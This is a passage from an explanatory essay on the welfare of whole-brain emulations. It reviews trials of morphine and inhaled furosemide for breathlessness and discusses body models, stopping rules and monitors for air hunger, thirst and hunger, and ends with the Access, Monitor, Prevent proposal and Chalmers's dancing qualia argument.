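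Researchers do not know exactly which cells morphine acts on to produce this relief. *Nucleus Tractus Solitarius Neurons Activated by Hypercapnia and Hypoxia* examines a brainstem nucleus that receives signals from the lungs and carotid bodies. Morphine suppressed the breathing response to carbon dioxide in mice, but the neurons that carbon dioxide activated in this nucleus lacked the mu opioid receptor, morphine's main target. The drug may act on the nerve endings that send signals to these neurons, or somewhere else.

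### Morphine in daily life

The laboratory results gave doctors good reason to expect that morphine would help people with chronic breathlessness. Ekström and Janssen (2023), in *Should opioids be used for breathlessness and in whom?*, describe an analysis of early trials, mostly small and short, in which opioids reduced breathlessness by about 0.8 points out of 10. Larger trials have not confirmed this benefit.

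| People | Treatment | Effect on breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 284 with various diseases | Morphine, 20 mg a day for a week | None on the main measure |
| 155 with chronic breathlessness | Oxycodone, 15 mg a day for a week | None on the main measure |
| 156 with COPD | Morphine, up to 32 mg a day for three weeks | None |
| 111 with COPD | Morphine, up to 30 mg a day for four weeks | No consistent change, but better overall health scores |
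| 143, mostly with lung disease | Morphine, 10–20 mg a day for eight weeks | None |
| 58 with COPD | Morphine, 20 mg a day, or a fentanyl patch, for 11 days each | None |

Johnson, Williams and colleagues, in *Comparing the effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and implementation of low-dose oral modified release morphine*, report one of the two most recent trials, the British trial of 143 people. After four weeks, worst breathlessness was 0.09 points higher with morphine than with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 lower to 0.75 higher. In the other, *Fentanyl or morphine for persistent dyspnoea in COPD*, van Dijk, Mooren and colleagues (2026) gave each patient fentanyl, morphine and a placebo in random order, and 37 of the 58 finished. Average breathlessness was 0.08 points lower with morphine than with placebo, with an interval from 0.50 lower to 0.34 higher. Van Dijk and colleagues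 treat one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Both intervals exclude an average benefit that large, so the trials are evidence against one.

This does not contradict the experiment with six volunteers. The volunteers received their dose all at once and rated a single sensation at a fixed carbon dioxide level. The patients mostly took slow-release capsules or tablets, and their breathlessness was probably a mixture of air hunger, effort and tightness.

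Patients can also choose how active to be, so if morphine let someone climb more stairs before becoming equally breathless, their daily rating might not change. *Opioids for the palliation of symptoms in people with serious respiratory illness* (2024) pooled earlier trials and found that opioids eased breathlessness during laboratory exercise but not in daily life, which fits this idea. In the British trial, people on morphine did 9.5 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, but the difference was no longer significant after Johnson and colleagues corrected for the number of measures they tested. The three-week COPD trial counted steps and found no clear change.

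Morphine also has risks. Johnson and colleagues recorded 251 adverse events with morphine and 162 with placebo. *The effects of low dose morphine on sleep and breathlessness* (2025) reports that carbon dioxide levels during sleep were 3.3 mmHg higher with morphine. *Low dose of morphine to relieve dyspnea in acute respiratory failure*, a pilot trial with 22 intensive-care patients, found that morphine eased breathlessness for the first four hours but not significantly over 24 hours. More of the patients who received morphine needed a breathing tube.

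### Strengthening the relief signal

Inhaled furosemide, a diuretic, might relieve air hunger by making each breath feel larger. In rats, inhaling it makes the slowly adapting stretch receptors in the lungs more sensitive.

*Inhaled furosemide for relief of air hunger versus sense of breathing effort* (Grogono, Butler and colleagues, 2018) tested the drug on 16 healthy volunteers, who inhaled a mist of furosemide or salt water. When they inhaled salt water, they also received a little furosemide through a vein, so that a full bladder would not reveal which mist they had inhaled. Inhaled furosemide reduced air hunger by 9.7 points more than salt water did, on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly change the sense of effort when the same people breathed against a resistance. The eight people who inhaled furosemide twice got about twice as much relief from the second dose as from the first.

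Another trial, in 2017, found no significant difference between furosemide and salt water. Furosemide lowered discomfort by 17 points and salt water lowered it by 13. Grogono and colleagues suspect a placebo effect, because the researchers had told those volunteers that two of their three treatments were active when only one was. That is plausible, but the two small trials leave the size of furosemide's own effect uncertain.

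If furosemide works as Grogono and colleagues think, it relieves air hunger without acting on pain. A developer could imitate it by strengthening the stretch signal from an emulation's lungs. This would help only if the simulated lungs moved, because otherwise there would be no stretch signal to strengthen.

### Virtual painkillers

The "virtual painkillers" Sandberg suggests could be any of several changes to an emulation, which would affect feelings other than pain differently.

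| Change to the emulation | Likely effect on air hunger | Likely effect on thirst and hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the nociceptors | Little or none | Little or none |
| Copy the action of morphine | Substantial relief, at least for a time | No good reason to expect relief |
| Block the insula | Possibly weaker | Probably still present |

Simulating morphine's effects is the most promising of these options for air hunger. Its value for hunger is doubtful, because drugs that activate opioid receptors tend to make rodents eat more. Three patients with tumours in the insula had blunted air hunger before surgery, but a man who had lost both insulas still reported hunger and thirst.

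The program could apply a virtual opioid only to chosen neurons, so the drug need not cause nausea or constipation. But someone would have to know which neurons to choose, and the emulation would need a model of their opioid receptors or some substitute for it. A simple fly model that uses the same equation for every neuron has no receptors for virtual morphine to act on.

If the emulated brain controlled its own lungs, the drug would also change how it breathed. For a brain that breathes 2 litres a minute for each mmHg of carbon dioxide above 38, weakening that response by 28% would raise resting carbon dioxide by less than 1 mmHg. The effect at rest is small, but the brain would cope less well with exercise or a faulty airway. If the body model held breathing constant instead, the drug would leave the fault in place and dull only part of the response to it.

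In 2014, Sandberg wrote that developers could in theory control an emulation's pain systems perfectly, but warned that careless research could cause undetected distress if some systems of suffering remained undiscovered. Researchers have already discovered the circuits for air hunger and thirst, but a team that checked only for pain would still miss them.

### Giving the brain the right readings

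Most of the faults that could cause air hunger, thirst or hunger are in the body model, so it makes sense to correct the body before altering the brain. The simplest way is to hold carbon dioxide, salt and the hormones that signal energy stores at constant, comfortable values.

No single set of values would suit every brain. To keep about 98% of people like Chapman and colleagues' healthy controls below their threshold for air hunger, a developer would have to set carbon dioxide at 33 mmHg, two standard deviations below the average threshold. People with sleep apnea stop breathing in their sleep at about that level.

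It would be better to measure each animal's own carbon dioxide, osmolality and leptin before scanning its brain, using a blood sample taken while it is rested, fed and watered. This would cost almost nothing compared with the scan. Without these measurements, researchers could start the emulation with low carbon dioxide and raise it slowly until the command to breathe reached a normal resting strength.

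Constant readings make an emulation less accurate, because running would not raise its carbon dioxide and drinking would not lower its salt. An emulated mouse that was never hungry or thirsty would also be little use in many standard experiments, because researchers usually restrict a mouse's food or water so that it will work for a reward. Researchers would have to find another reward or let the mouse get mildly thirsty.

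A body model should also supply relief. The simplest version is a simulated lung that stretches whenever the brain commands a breath, and a mouth and throat that respond to a drink. But relief without any change in the body can wear off, as it does in animals that drink without absorbing water. It can also hide a fault, because the emulation may behave normally for a while even though its salt reading is still too high. The model should therefore correct the simulated deficit as well as signal relief.

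### Letting the emulation act

An emulation that can breathe, drink and eat can correct many errors that its developers never notice, such as lungs that deliver slightly too little air. The developers must simulate blood gases, fluids and digestion, and connect the right motor neurons to each. The emulation will then spend part of every run eating and drinking, and runs will diverge, making them harder to compare. Delays in the feedback loop can also cause swings in breathing that constant blood-gas readings would avoid.

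Volunteers in air hunger experiments are also protected by their ability to stop. An emulated person could have a button or a phrase that restores comfortable readings. An emulated mouse could have a lever, like the one that living mice learned to press to switch off their thirst neurons. Teaching the mouse what the lever does would expose it to some discomfort. The mouse might also press it for other reasons, and letting subjects end an experiment will lose some data. These drawbacks are acceptable in research on people, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't be in research on emulations.

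### Silencing the alarms

A developer could instead silence the thirst neurons, AgRP neurons or chemoreceptors. This would prevent some false alarms that a better body model would not, such as those caused by errors in the brain's wiring.

Silencing the neurons or sensors behind these feelings could have unpredictable results. Killing AgRP neurons in adult mice may replace hunger with something like nausea. People with damage to the brain's salt sensors can lose their thirst and let their blood become dangerously salty, so doctors have to tell them how much to drink. Constant readings would protect an emulation from that danger, but they would also leave less reason to silence the sensors.

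Chemoreceptors also help sustain breathing, particularly in sleep. Silencing them would change signals throughout the brainstem, including some unrelated to distress. The model would no longer have the same internal dynamics as the original brain, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it would be less of an emulation. Silencing them temporarily during a fault is easier to justify than making it a permanent part of the design.

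### Separate tests and stopping rules

Developers can find many faults before they involve an emulated brain. They can connect the body model to a simple formula for breathing and drinking, then simulate sleep, exercise, meals and a blocked airway. The formula has no plausible capacity to suffer, so these tests carry almost no risk. They would reveal a wrong constant or a missing lung signal, but not a mismatch between the body and a particular brain.

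The brain is harder to test in parts. Running only the brainstem would show how its breathing command responds to carbon dioxide, but if basic feelings arise in the brainstem, that test could itself cause air hunger. Short runs that start from low carbon dioxide would reduce the risk but miss slow changes such as adaptation.

Once brain and body are running together, the program can stop automatically when a reading passes a limit, but it has to check often. If a fault suddenly raised carbon dioxide from a comfortable level to one that would become intolerable, air hunger would reach 20% of the scale after 11 seconds and 70% after a minute, assuming the usual time constant of about 50 seconds. Checking once a minute would therefore be too slow. The time between checks also has to be measured in the brain's simulated time, because a brain running 100 times faster than real time goes through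 those 11 seconds in about a tenth of a second.

Strict limits will end some harmless runs. They can also bias the results, because the runs that finish will be the ones where the animal stayed comfortable. If a team restarts by repeatedly reloading a saved state from shortly before the fault, the emulation may go through the same distress each time.

### What to monitor

An emulation is much easier to monitor than a patient because the program holds the state of every simulated neuron. A developer could read even the brainstem's breathing neurons at every step, but it would be hard to know what their activity means.

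| Activity to monitor | When it rises | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory drive | High carbon dioxide or low oxygen | It is also high when lung movement is relieving the air hunger |
| Thirst neurons | Salty blood or low blood volume | It can fall after a drink that the body never absorbs |
| AgRP neurons | Low energy stores | It falls at the sight of food, while the drive to eat continues |
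| Insula | Air hunger, pain, thirst and hunger | It does not identify the feeling, and some feelings survive without it |

For air hunger, the most useful measure is probably the gap between the command to breathe and the movement of the lungs. If D is the strength of the command and S is the lung-stretch signal, the gap is

G = D − kS,

where a developer chooses k so that G is zero during comfortable breathing at rest. A gap that stays positive for more than a few seconds would be a reason to stop the run. This would detect motionless lungs even when carbon dioxide was normal, which a limit on carbon dioxide alone would miss.

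The gap still doesn't measure feeling. One recruit in the study by Grogono and colleagues reported almost no breathlessness at up to 54 mmHg of carbon dioxide and stopped only because of light-headedness, so a monitor might have raised a false alarm for that person. For thirst, the median preoptic nucleus is a better place to look than the salt sensors, which can stay active after thirst has gone. For hunger, a team would need to track AgRP activity over at least the previous half-hour, along with the leptin reading.

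### Access, Monitor, Prevent

The Access, Monitor, Prevent (AMP) strategy tries to connect this kind of monitoring to what a digital mind would feel. Its proponents want developers to create advanced digital systems only if people can infer what a system experiences from its functional states, meaning the states that matter to how it works. Developers would then monitor those states and prevent any that mark suffering in humans.

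Access depends on a test of "functional connectedness". A system passes if a series of small replacements could turn a normally functioning human into that system while preserving the fine-grained organisation that determines behaviour. Each step may replace no more than 10% of the whole. The laws of nature must allow every stage, but nobody has to carry out the replacements. AMP's proponents think whole-brain emulations are the best candidates because they are designed to copy the brain's organisation.

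The test relies on David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, which concludes that a digital copy with the same organisation as a person's brain must have experiences like the original's (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Suppose instead that when the person looks at a red apple and sees red, the copy would see green. If the brain were turned into the copy one part at a time, replacing some part would have to change the experience noticeably. A surgeon could install both versions of that part, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the colour the person saw, but both versions send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person would keep saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change.

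The argument is less convincing when applied to the strength of a feeling. Suppose the person's thirst is 8 out of 10 and the copy feels none. With ten steps, the thirst could fall by only 0.8 points at each step. That is less than the one-point change that van Dijk and colleagues count as meaningful for breathlessness, and a person might well not notice it. With more steps, the changes could be even smaller.

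Other critics reject the argument for colours too. Some point out that people often miss large changes in what they see, though usually when their attention is elsewhere. Supporters of integrated information theory, such as Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, hold that consciousness depends on the hardware's physical cause-and-effect structure, so an ordinary computer could run a perfect emulation with almost no consciousness. AMP's proponents acknowledge the conflict and reject the theory on other grounds. People who doubt that silicon parts could ever replace living neurons would say the series of replacements is impossible, in which case the system fails the test.

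If the argument works, it shows that a conscious emulation's experiences would resemble those of the human at the other end of the series. It does not prove that the emulation is conscious, but it supports treating an emulated brain's air hunger circuits as evidence of air hunger rather than of some unfamiliar state.

In its strict form, AMP also forbids simply removing an emulation's "pain center", because the altered system would no longer be connected to a normal human, and nobody could be confident of what it felt. Its proponents discuss looser versions that would accept a human on a drug as the starting point. Those versions might allow a faithful virtual copy of morphine but would still forbid deleting the insula. Correcting the simulated body avoids the problem because it leaves the brain unchanged.

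AMP needs reliable markers of suffering, which would have to include markers of air hunger, thirst and hunger. People can help find these markers by describing what they feel while researchers record their brain activity. AMP's proponents leave animals for future work, but the first emulated mammal will probably be a mouse, and researchers have no accepted way to measure air hunger even in living mice.
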